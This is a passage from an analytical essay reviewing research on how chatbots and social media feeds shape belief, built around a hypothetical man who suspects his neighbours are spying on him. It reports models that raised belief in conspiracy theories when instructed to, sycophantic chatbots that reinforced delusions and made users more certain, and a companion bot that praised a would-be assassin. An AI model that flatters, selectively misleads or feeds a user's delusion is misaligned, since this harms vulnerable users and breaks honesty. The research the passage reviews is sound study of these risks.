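To test the role of evidence, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation between the versions they tested. At 0.3 points per claim, a conversation would need about ten more claims than the message to account for the whole 2.9-point gap, but the average conversation in the study contained 5.6. This calculation is rough, because the average covers many models and GPT-4o may have made more claims than most, but it suggests that factual claims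 may not explain the whole gap.

A later set of experiments shows how much the quantity of text matters in a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters took around a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words. The models wrote 294 words almost instantly and were 4.6 points more persuasive.

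The researchers then coached the debaters and limited a model to writing at roughly human length and speed. Under these limits, the model did 4.2 points worse, which left it level with the coached debaters. It was still answering people, and they stayed for about as many turns, so it lost its lead only because it wrote less and more slowly. But nobody in these experiments read a fixed text, so we can't tell how persuasive the same large number of facts would have been on a page.

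The advantage of conversation over fixed text mostly disappears when both present similar arguments. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue against the views of about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. One group read a generic message, another read a message tailored to them, and a third argued with the model for six turns. All three groups moved by similar amounts, typically between 2.5 and 4 points across the experiments. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of two points, so an advantage like the one for GPT-4o would probably have shown up.

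A fourth group had a motivational interview, a counselling technique in which the interviewer draws out people's own reasons for changing. The model offered no arguments and responded only to what participants typed. This was the most responsive of the four treatments and generally the least effective. If getting a response were persuasive in itself, the interview should have done better. However, the interview was meant to lead people away from what they already thought, whereas the man's chatbot agreed with him.

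Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, controlled the content more strictly. One group read a list of arguments about immigration, and another talked to GPT-4o, which had the same list. Both groups moved about 10 percentage points closer to a moderate position, with no significant difference between them. But with around 280 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a three-point gap. The chatbot group enjoyed the experience more and felt that it better addressed their own concerns.

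Feeling understood isn't the same as changing one's mind, and people can misjudge how an experience has affected them, so a user's impression that a chatbot has or hasn't changed their view is weak evidence. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented the same five arguments and facts, about recycling or public transport, as an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. The chatbot increased how important people said the topic was to them. People who played the game reported learning less than those who read the essay, but scored higher on a quiz the next day.

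In daily life the alternative to a chatbot is often a search engine. *Search or Chat?* (2026) compared people who used one or the other to learn about a debated topic. Similar proportions in the two groups strengthened, weakened or reversed their opinions, and about two-thirds of the chatbot users didn't change theirs at all.

On this evidence, conversation probably persuades mainly because people take in more material that way. When the arguments are the same, getting replies probably adds little. This fits the control view fairly well. The company influences how much its chatbot writes and how accurate it is, and a publisher who could get readers to absorb as much evidence might have a similar effect.

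### Talking people out of conspiracy beliefs and into them

Conspiracy beliefs resemble the man's suspicion more than opinions on immigration do. An influential theory holds that such beliefs meet psychological needs, which would make them very hard to change with facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the facts were too weak or general. They had 2,190 believers discuss their theories with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the evidence each person had given. Belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months.

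*Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 participants, varied the conversation in eight ways. The effect persisted when people knew the model was meant to change their minds and when its answers were short. It disappeared only when the model had to persuade them without giving counterevidence. In a further experiment with 955 people, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the conversations reduced belief even when participants thought the AI was human.

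The best evidence that conversation changes beliefs more than fixed text comes from *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), which examined conspiracy theories about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days of each shooting, the study recruited people who suspected a conspiracy. Some talked to a model that argued against their suspicion, some read a list of 15 checked facts, and the rest discussed with a model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

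The conversation lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list did after the first shooting, and by 6.5 points more after the second. The list lowered it by only about a point more than the chat about pets. Little was known about Trump's attacker, so in those conversations the model relied less on facts than it does with older theories. It asked more questions, such as what evidence would count for or against the suspicion, and more often advised people to wait. This suggests that conversation does not work only by supplying facts.

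In the first experiment, 32 people abandoned the conversation about the shooting, while nobody abandoned the list. If the people who left were the hardest to persuade, the conversation's advantage over the list could disappear. The second experiment's result holds even under that assumption.

The other reason is that everyone received the same list of 15 facts, whether they thought the Israeli secret service had killed Kirk or suspected a police cover-up. The list may have failed because it didn't address each reader's particular theory, just as the surveillance book doesn't address the man's van. Real books often have the same problem, so this is a fair comparison of what books and chatbots usually achieve. But it doesn't show that getting a reply matters in itself, because a leaflet written for people with one particular theory might have worked as well as the chatbot.

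Models can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, which put them in much the same position as the man. A model then argued for or against it. Without its safeguards, GPT-4o raised belief by 13.6 points or lowered it by 12.1, depending on its instructions. The standard version, with safeguards, produced similar shifts of 11.9 points up and 12.9 down.

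Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced how much it could raise belief, to 4.6 points, but it could still lower belief by 11. Some of the remaining increase came from the model picking true facts that all supported one side, as in citing the three signs of spying but not the nine against it.

Among the newer models in the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and people who talked to it ended up 14 points less convinced. In all four experiments, a second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief, and in the first experiment it left people less convinced than they had been at the start.

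These models had instructions to mislead, which the company behind the man's chatbot presumably never gave. The experiments also didn't test a pamphlet with the same false claims, so they can't show that a chatbot misleads people better than print does. They do support the control view, because a short instruction to be truthful removed more than half of the misleading effect, and companies write such instructions.

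### What feeds do over minutes, days and weeks

A feed rarely argues with anyone. Researchers who want to know its effect change which posts or videos people see, or in what order.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and controlled its recommendations (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). Nearly 9,000 people took part in four experiments. They watched videos for 23 minutes on average (University of Pennsylvania, *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*). More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. This is good evidence against the idea that one evening of recommendations radicalises people, but weaker evidence about someone who has watched 200 clips about hidden cameras over several months.

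Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, ran a ten-day experiment on the real feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The experiment used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or towards democracy, and moved them up or down the feed without deleting any. According to Northeastern University, people who saw more of these posts felt about two points cooler towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer felt about two points warmer.

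The longest of the three experiments also found changes in political opinion. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and inflation, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable.

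Switching off X's algorithm had no comparable effect, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* explains that users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. Their party loyalties didn't change.

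This may explain why earlier experiments, including a large one with Facebook's owner, Meta, found so little effect. The researchers mostly studied what happens when people leave an algorithmic feed. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that they couldn't tell whether the feed had influenced people before the experiment began.

If the man's video site has led him to subscribe to a dozen channels about surveillance, he will keep getting their clips even if the company corrects its recommendations. A chatbot's memory might similarly carry his suspicion into later conversations, but experiments with a single conversation can't detect that.

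### Why the two sets of results are hard to compare

The nine or ten points for a conversation and the two or five for a feed don't show that the chatbot is the stronger influence, because the points measure different things. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged positions on a scale of agreement, Piccardi's team measured warmth towards a group of people, and the 4.7 points in the study of X are a share of users. For example, if five people in a hundred each move 60 points on an agreement scale and the others don't move, the average shift is three points.

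The comparison groups in feed and chatbot experiments also differ. Feed researchers usually compare one feed with another, so everyone still sees political posts, while chatbot researchers often compare a persuasive conversation with no conversation on the subject. To make the experiments comparable, chatbot researchers could compare two ways of replying, as Costello and Pelrine's team did when they added the instruction to be truthful. Alternatively, feed researchers could compare a feed full of clips about hidden cameras with one that had none.

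Participants in the chatbot studies also usually gave their opinion within minutes of the conversation, while X's users answered after weeks. If about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's nine-point effect lasts a month, fewer than four points would remain. The models' replies were also meant to persuade, whereas X's formula promotes posts based on the reactions they are likely to get.

The hardest difference to correct for is how people come to use the product. Researchers paid participants to discuss an issue they hadn't chosen, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would otherwise have such demanding political conversations. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes simulations in which persuasion by language model cost $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But the researchers who ran the simulations found that traditional methods still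 reach large numbers of people more easily. A feed can reach people who aren't looking for politics, because it can show a political clip to someone who came for the football.

In an election, the number of people reached may matter more than how persuasive each conversation is. The man's case is different because he went to the chatbot himself, with a question that was keeping him awake. Studies that assign people to talk to a chatbot may overestimate how many people it influences and still underestimate its effect on those who seek it out.

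### An experiment that would settle it

A better test would use the same claim, population and evidence for every format. The claim should be a common and fairly harmless suspicion, such as the belief that phones listen to conversations to choose adverts. Researchers would recruit people who are unsure about it and give everyone the same twelve facts, with about nine minutes to take them in.

One group would read the twelve facts as a chapter of a book. Another would scroll through short posts by different people, and software would rank the posts by what each participant had lingered on. A third would talk to a chatbot that could use only those facts. A control group would read about something else.

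A fifth group would read the transcript of somebody else's conversation with the chatbot, seeing the same words but in answer to another person's questions. If the people who had the conversations changed their beliefs more than the readers did, being answered individually would have an effect of its own. The text alone would explain the change if it were equal in both groups.

The number of people needed in each group, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, is roughly

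*n* = 15.7 × (*s* / *d*)²

where *s* is the standard deviation of the changes in belief and *d* is the difference between two groups. If *s* is 20 points, finding a three-point difference takes about 700 people per group, or 3,500 in all. Finding a one-point difference takes about 6,300 per group.

To learn about chosen exposure, the researchers could let a second set of participants pick their own format. They should ask everyone about their suspicion again after a month and check whether people had acted on it, such as by turning off their phone's microphone. Everyone would receive the evidence on both sides at the end.

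Even this experiment would test the effect of arguments, while the man received only agreement. The researchers should therefore run it again without the twelve facts, so that the chapter, the posts and the chatbot offer only assurance that the suspicion makes sense.

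## Whether the user or the chatbot drives the belief

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the model which side to argue, but nobody told the man's chatbot to convince him of anything. He brought the suspicion and the chatbot agreed with it, so one could argue that he drove the belief himself. Yet he was more certain at the end of the conversation than at the start, without having learned anything new about his neighbours.

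A feedback loop would explain this. The man writes that his neighbours may be watching him. The model's reply depends on what he has written, so it tends to fit his suspicion. He takes the reply as new evidence and writes a more confident message, which shapes the next reply.

### Five replies that agree

Suppose the man first thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that his neighbours are spying on him, or odds of 1 to 9. The chatbot then agrees with him five times. He assumes that it is twice as likely to agree if they are spying as if they aren't, so by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, each reply doubles the odds. His estimate rises to 18 per cent, then 31, 47, 64 and finally 78.

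His arithmetic is correct, but he wrongly assumes that each reply is separate evidence. If the model would have agreed whether or not anyone was spying, he should still be at 10 per cent after five replies, or after 500. Even if the first reply was evidence, the other four may only have repeated it.

Batista and Griffiths (2026) give a general version of this argument in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They compare a chatbot that draws its examples from the world with one that draws them from what we would expect to see if the user's hypothesis were true. The first chatbot brings users closer to the truth. Users who mistake the second for the first become surer of whatever they suggested, but as a group they get no closer to the truth, because the examples contain no information beyond what the users supplied.

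Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. People tend to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it and received another three numbers from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. When the new numbers were random even ones, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9 per cent when GPT-5.1 chose the numbers without special instructions.

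Confidence rose by about 5 points with the ordinary chatbot and fell by 57 with the random numbers. The second figure is less certain, because 16 per cent of the random group left before giving a final rating. The puzzle also mattered to nobody, unlike the van. But participants chose the guess and the chatbot chose the evidence for it, two choices that the user view treats as one.

### Why a perfect reasoner can spiral

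The man made a mistake that a better reasoner might have avoided. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether perfect reasoning would protect a user. In their model, a user wants to know which of two claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50 per cent. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

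1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so with a probability of 70 per cent.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever reply will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if that means making something up. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random.
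4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot always reports at random.

Each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, because 0.6 divided by 0.4 is 1.5. She therefore passes 99 per cent confidence in the false claim once twelve more replies have supported it than opposed it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral if it happens within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π they tried. Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot and happened in half the conversations with one that was always sycophantic. Even at π = 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot.

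The user does nothing wrong at step 4. But if chance evidence at the start favours the false claim, she becomes more likely to voice it, which brings more support for it. The chatbot has no aim of its own in the model, and other simulated users become just as sure of the truth. Chandra and colleagues also tried a chatbot that made up claims at random, whatever the user thought. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one, so false information alone doesn't explain the result.

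"Ideal" here means that she reasons perfectly from a false assumption, and a defender of the user view could say that she should have questioned the assumption. The researchers therefore simulated a user who has been warned that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often from its replies. She spirals much less, but when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, she still spirals more than she would with an impartial chatbot. Above that range, the flattery is so constant that she notices it and stops listening.

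Her remaining risk is small. A reasoner whose assumptions are correct can rarely be 99 per cent sure of something false. The model's settings imply that this happens to at most about one warned user in a hundred, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. But that would be a lot of people if everyone with a chatbot faced the same risk. Real users may also do worse than ideal ones. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

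Restricting the chatbot to true statements also reduces the problem without solving it, because the chatbot can still choose which piece of evidence to report. Each piece has a 40 per cent chance of pointing the wrong way, so the chance that at least one of two does is 64 per cent (1 − 0.6²). While the user keeps voicing the false claim, a fully sycophantic chatbot can therefore support it with something true 64 per cent of the time. Costello and Pelrine's team similarly found that a model they had told to be accurate could still strengthen real people's conspiracy beliefs by picking its facts. In the simulations, the truthful chatbot misled the warned user more than the one that could invent evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection is harder to detect than invention.

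The simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot, whereas the man could look out of the window or ask his friend. The model shows that a spiral doesn't require stupidity or illness, but we can't use it to estimate how often real people, who have other sources, get into one.

### What agreement does to ordinary users

Experiments on real people can test the loop more directly by giving similar users different chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how agreeable the chatbots were. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts where other members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, 11 leading models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

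The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a model that either took their side or disapproved of their actions. After eight turns, those whose model took their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply.

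Participants were randomly assigned to a model, so the two groups brought similar quarrels and similar opinions of themselves. The difference in what they believed afterwards must have come from the replies. This is good evidence that a chatbot does more than repeat users' existing beliefs back to them.

The study by Cheng and colleagues doesn't show how much of the difference between the groups came from agreement. It had no neutral group, and the disapproval that the other group got may have made people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, as we would expect from Goldberg's principle about silence.

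*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. A neutral group chatted about cats and dogs instead. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, the first experiment used GPT-4o to discuss gun control, and the later ones added other topics and newer models. Agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect.

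The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave participants facts that supported their side, and others only told them that they had a point. Opinions became more extreme mainly because of the one-sided facts, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. So "Your suspicion makes sense" may have convinced the man less than a list of true facts about small cameras would have. But it may still have kept him talking, and the loop continues only if he sends another message.

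Agreeable models don't always strengthen people's views. Human Progress quotes the summary of an experiment in which 1,500 people got advice from a language model on 30 kinds of decision. The model flattered them and mostly gave reasons for their first inclination, but on average its advice moved them away from it. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite. Perhaps people already knew the reasons for their own choice and learned only from the few opposing ones. The reply about the van gave the man no opposing reasons.

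### What the chatbot replaces

Ben Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), accepts the results of Cheng's team but not the conclusion that sycophantic chatbots are harmful. He argues that harm depends on what people would have done without the chatbot. In one of the experiments, the researchers told the comparison model to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The people who were less agreeable than chatbots were strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. Someone who has quarrelled with his wife is more likely to ring a friend than to consult either, and the friend may take his side more readily than any chatbot.

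Tappin's other examples show that a chatbot's apparent effect depends on what it is compared with. In one experiment on loneliness, people spent 15 minutes talking to OpenAI's GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness about equally, and the other two activities didn't reduce it.

Without the chatbot, the man might have rung the friend who points out that vans park on every street, or a brother who distrusts the neighbours even more than he does. He might also have sat at the window until three in the morning. The chatbot harmed him compared with ringing the friend, but perhaps not compared with the other two.

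This objection is sound if the question is whether chatbots do more harm than good overall, but it does less to excuse a company. A pharmacist who hands over the wrong pills can't defend herself by saying that the customer's brother would have given him worse ones. The company also had a different choice from the man's, because it was deciding how agreeable to make the chatbot rather than whether to use one. Cheng's team made roughly the right comparison for the company's choice, though a company could replace flattery with something milder than a model that condemns its users.

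The alternatives may also change as people use chatbots. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one lasting three weeks. People who used an agreeable chatbot came to find dealing with other people harder and less rewarding. If that happened to the man, the chatbot would be part of the reason he didn't ring his friend.

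### Nineteen people and 390,000 messages

None of these experiments tried to produce a delusion, which would be unethical. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) instead examined the chat logs of 19 people who had already had delusional episodes while using chatbots. Among those whose model was known, most had mainly used GPT-4o. Many of the 19 came to believe that the chatbot was conscious or that they had made a great scientific discovery.

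A language model labelled each of the 390,447 messages according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The model flagged 15 per cent of the users' messages and 29 per cent of the chatbots'. Human raters would have disagreed with about a quarter of the flags on chatbot messages and a third of those on user messages.

The researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds that later messages would be delusional too. They assumed that each message's effect fades over the following turns and adds to whatever remains of earlier effects. The user and the chatbot can each influence themselves and the other, which gives four pathways.

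| Pathway | Strength at first | Turns until half has faded | Average influence over the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths and averages are on a logarithmic scale, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A user's delusional message had by far the largest immediate effect on the chatbot, but it had mostly faded after a turn or two. Over whole conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was by far the strongest. Its average of 1.09 roughly triples the odds, which would raise the chance of a delusional reply from about 7 per cent to about 19 per cent.

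The model's input includes its own earlier replies, so once it has written three paragraphs about the camera in the van, a fourth fits better than a sudden doubt. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after somebody has pushed it. Their results suggest that a chatbot's consistency with itself matters more in such delusions than sycophancy, which they say people usually blame.

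They also tested the idea that chatbots only echo their users. When they left out any influence of the chatbot on the user, their analysis fitted the logs significantly worse. But with so many messages, even a weak influence would produce a significant difference, and an earlier message can predict a later one without causing it. For example, a user who hasn't slept for three nights may write things that draw out stranger replies, and then write stranger things himself because of the lack of sleep, not the replies.

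The 19 people shared their logs through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, or through contacts in the media. Nobody collected logs from people who voiced the same ideas but lost interest, or whose chatbot talked them out of it. The logs can therefore show how a chatbot reinforces a delusion, but not how often this happens. They also can't show whether these 19 people would have become deluded without a chatbot. The same limits apply to the almost 300 cases the Human Line Project has documented.

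Simulations avoid the ethical problem, but a simulated user may not react as a person would. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) named their account of the loop, *Technological folie à deux*, after a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play both the user and the chatbot in 300 short conversations, which opened with the user wondering why colleagues hadn't invited them to lunch. Paranoia spread in both directions. The user's messages predicted the chatbot's next reply slightly better (a coefficient of 0.45) than the chatbot's predicted the user's (0.37). Because the simulated user was also a language model, and language models readily go along with what they read, the result shows how such a model adapts to a suspicious user but very little about how people react to the model.

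### Whose belief it is

In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler doubts that such beliefs belong to only one party. She draws on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can take place partly in the tools we use. In the standard example, a man with Alzheimer's disease called Otto keeps addresses in a notebook, which he uses as other people use memory. A chatbot can serve as a notebook, but Osler argues that it also seems to be a companion who shares the user's world and can confirm the user's beliefs about it.

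Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth and whom Voinea and colleagues also discuss. Before he climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021, he told his Replika companion, Sarai, that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. He could have planned the attack in a diary, but a diary couldn't have answered when he asked whether it still loved him. Psychiatrists have long observed that people often don't act on their delusions. Osler speculates that Sarai's agreement made Chail's delusions feel real enough to act on. But he had psychosis, and one case can't show what he would have done with only a diary.

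Osler's account also contains some of the best support for the view that the user drives the belief. Chail supplied the delusion, and chatbots generally build on whatever the user tells them. Osler describes asking Anthropic's Claude how to recover an inheritance that her mother was hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude treated the vault as real and suggested talking to her mother or hiring a lawyer. She doubts that better fact-checking will fully fix this, because a chatbot has to rely on the user's description of their mother. The man's chatbot likewise couldn't see the van and had to rely on what he told it.

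But saying that the belief is spread across the man and the chatbot doesn't settle who is responsible for it. On this theory, Otto's notebook is part of his memory, yet nobody blames the notebook for a wrong address. If the notebook rewrote his entries, people might blame the company that sold it to him.

Calling the man the author is most accurate for his first message, in which he picked the subject and brought up the curtain and the van. By the fifth message, he was answering a text that he had only partly written, in which the chatbot may have treated the camera as a fact several times. In the odds example, his observations justified 10 per cent, and the chatbot's replies accounted for the rise to 78 per cent. He was largely weighing his own suspicion, which the chatbot had repeated to him in a way that made it look like somebody else's judgement. This weakens the argument from autonomy,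 which depends on his having weighed reasons for himself.

Some users also supply the later steps themselves. If the chatbot had suggested a delivery driver and the man had objected, started again and reworded his question until it agreed, he would have known that its agreement was weak evidence. He would have driven his belief much more than someone who asked once, was told he was right and kept asking.

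## How authoritative chatbots seem to users

The chatbot's words "Your suspicion makes sense" could make the man surer only if he gave them some weight, and he would have given them little in a fortune cookie. To find out what makes people believe an answer, researchers vary its format, length, tone or sources while keeping its content the same. They mostly use questions with known answers, such as how many bones the human body has, so that they can tell when people believe something false.

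### The same words on a page, in a chat and aloud

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 1,222 people received short answers to general questions. Some participants read the answers on what looked like an encyclopedia page, while others watched a chatbot type them or heard a voice assistant speak them. Half of the answers contained errors, some of which people could catch without knowing the subject. For example, one answer advised anyone who meets a wolf to make loud noises so that it doesn't notice them.

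In both experiments, people who heard the answers were worse at telling accurate ones from flawed ones than people who read the page. People who watched the chatbot did significantly worse than the page's readers in only one. Unlike the listeners, the chatbot's audience could reread a sentence, so something other than being unable to reread probably explains their result. The chatbot's audience had a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being, at about 3.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.5 for the page, and people with a stronger sense of this tended to find the answers more credible. That is only a correlation, and no participant asked the chatbot anything. Anderl and colleagues expect a real conversation to have a larger effect. The persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt this, because getting replies added little when the arguments were the same.

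Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, added other people's posts to the comparison. They showed 405 people in Poland four health claims as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. The format made no significant difference to the credibility of the true claims. The false claims promoted urine therapy and denied that most people with high blood pressure need medication. Their credibility scores were 2.17 out of 5 as an article, 2.56 as a chat and 2.83 as a forum post.

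The chat made false claims more credible than the article did, and the forum post made them more credible still. This fits poorly with the view that AI has an authority of its own. But the forum post carried a username that suggested medical expertise, and the article had a photograph and sharing buttons, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of conversation. On average, people leaned towards disbelieving the false claims in every format.

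Format can affect choices as well as ratings. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* reports that when some information about restaurants is missing, learning about them through a conversation instead of a page from the review site Yelp can change which one people choose.

### What the model knows and what people think it knows

A language model assigns each possible answer to an exam question a probability, which is a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right. Users normally see only the answer and an explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this information reaches users. In experiments with 301 people and three models, participants read the explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

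When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' explanations evidently didn't convey much of the information in their probabilities.

People also thought the answers were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions probably exaggerated the overestimate, because the researchers deliberately included many that the models found hard, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. Someone who correctly believed that chatbots are usually right would have overestimated them here. But the choice of questions can't explain why people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

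In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Those that began with "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. Long explanations raised it but did not make people better at spotting mistakes. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to write at length and sound convincing from human raters who prefer detailed explanations.

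They then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's probability, with "I am sure" for a high probability and "I am not sure" for a low one. In these cases, people's estimates were much closer to the truth. An honest expression of doubt can therefore help users, at least with exam and trivia questions.

Some ways of showing doubt may not help users tell strong claims from weak ones. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports an experiment on a sample representative of the US population, in which some participants saw highlighting that showed how confident an AI search engine was. The highlighting made them less willing to trust and share the information, whether the confidence was high or low. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) cite a study of another AI search engine, in which first-person expressions of uncertainty lowered both trust and agreement.

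The man's chatbot expressed no doubt. Its internal probabilities might not have helped him much, since the model could not have learned from any training text what his neighbours were doing. But the chatbot could easily have told him that it had no way of knowing.

### Links that few people check

Many chatbots now add links to their answers, which should make it easier for users to catch mistakes. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer. Some participants got answers with one or five numbered links. ChatGPT hadn't used the linked pages. The researchers found them afterward by searching the web for what it had written or, for some participants, took them at random from other people's questions.

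Links increased trust, and one link increased it as much as five did. Random links increased it less than relevant ones. *Human Trust in AI Search* also found that links made people trust AI answers more, even when the links were wrong or invented.

Ding's team counted an answer as checked even if the participant only moved the mouse over a link's number to see its address. Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers with links, or about 10 per cent. Those who checked trusted the answers less, either because they already had doubts or because of what they found. The researchers draw on the philosopher Annette Baier, whose work suggests that trusting people partly means not monitoring them, and by that measure participants trusted about 90 per cent of these answers.

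Ding and colleagues also found that people trusted answers to political questions more than other answers. After reading the questions, the researchers suspected that people often phrased political ones to fit what they already believed, and so got answers they liked. This result is the closest to the man's case, because his question also assumed his belief was true.

### Warmth and knowing the user

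In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six quiz questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. They could look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Some checked everything and others checked nothing. Whether people checked depended more on how much they already trusted chatbots than on the answer they were given. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm style.

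In *Personalized to Persuade*, the same researchers found no such effect on decisions. They told 407 people in the UK about an invented city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this, then talked to an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated. Some versions of the assistant added praise and emojis, and some related the arguments to the participant's job, studies or hobbies, which is the nearest these experiments come to testing a chatbot's memory.

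Neither warmth nor tailoring made people trust the assistant more or detectably changed their decisions. The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most, though the version that was both warm and tailored reduced it about as much. With each version, 54 to 60 per cent of the people who had first sided with the experts changed their minds.

The experiment had no group that read the same counterarguments on a page or heard them from a person, so the result may not show deference to a machine. People may have followed the last argument they encountered, especially since it was about a city that doesn't exist. Mentioning someone's job is also a crude substitute for remembering a quarrel from last month. The man might take a reply more seriously if it brought up something he had forgotten telling the chatbot.

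### Why people rely on what they say they distrust

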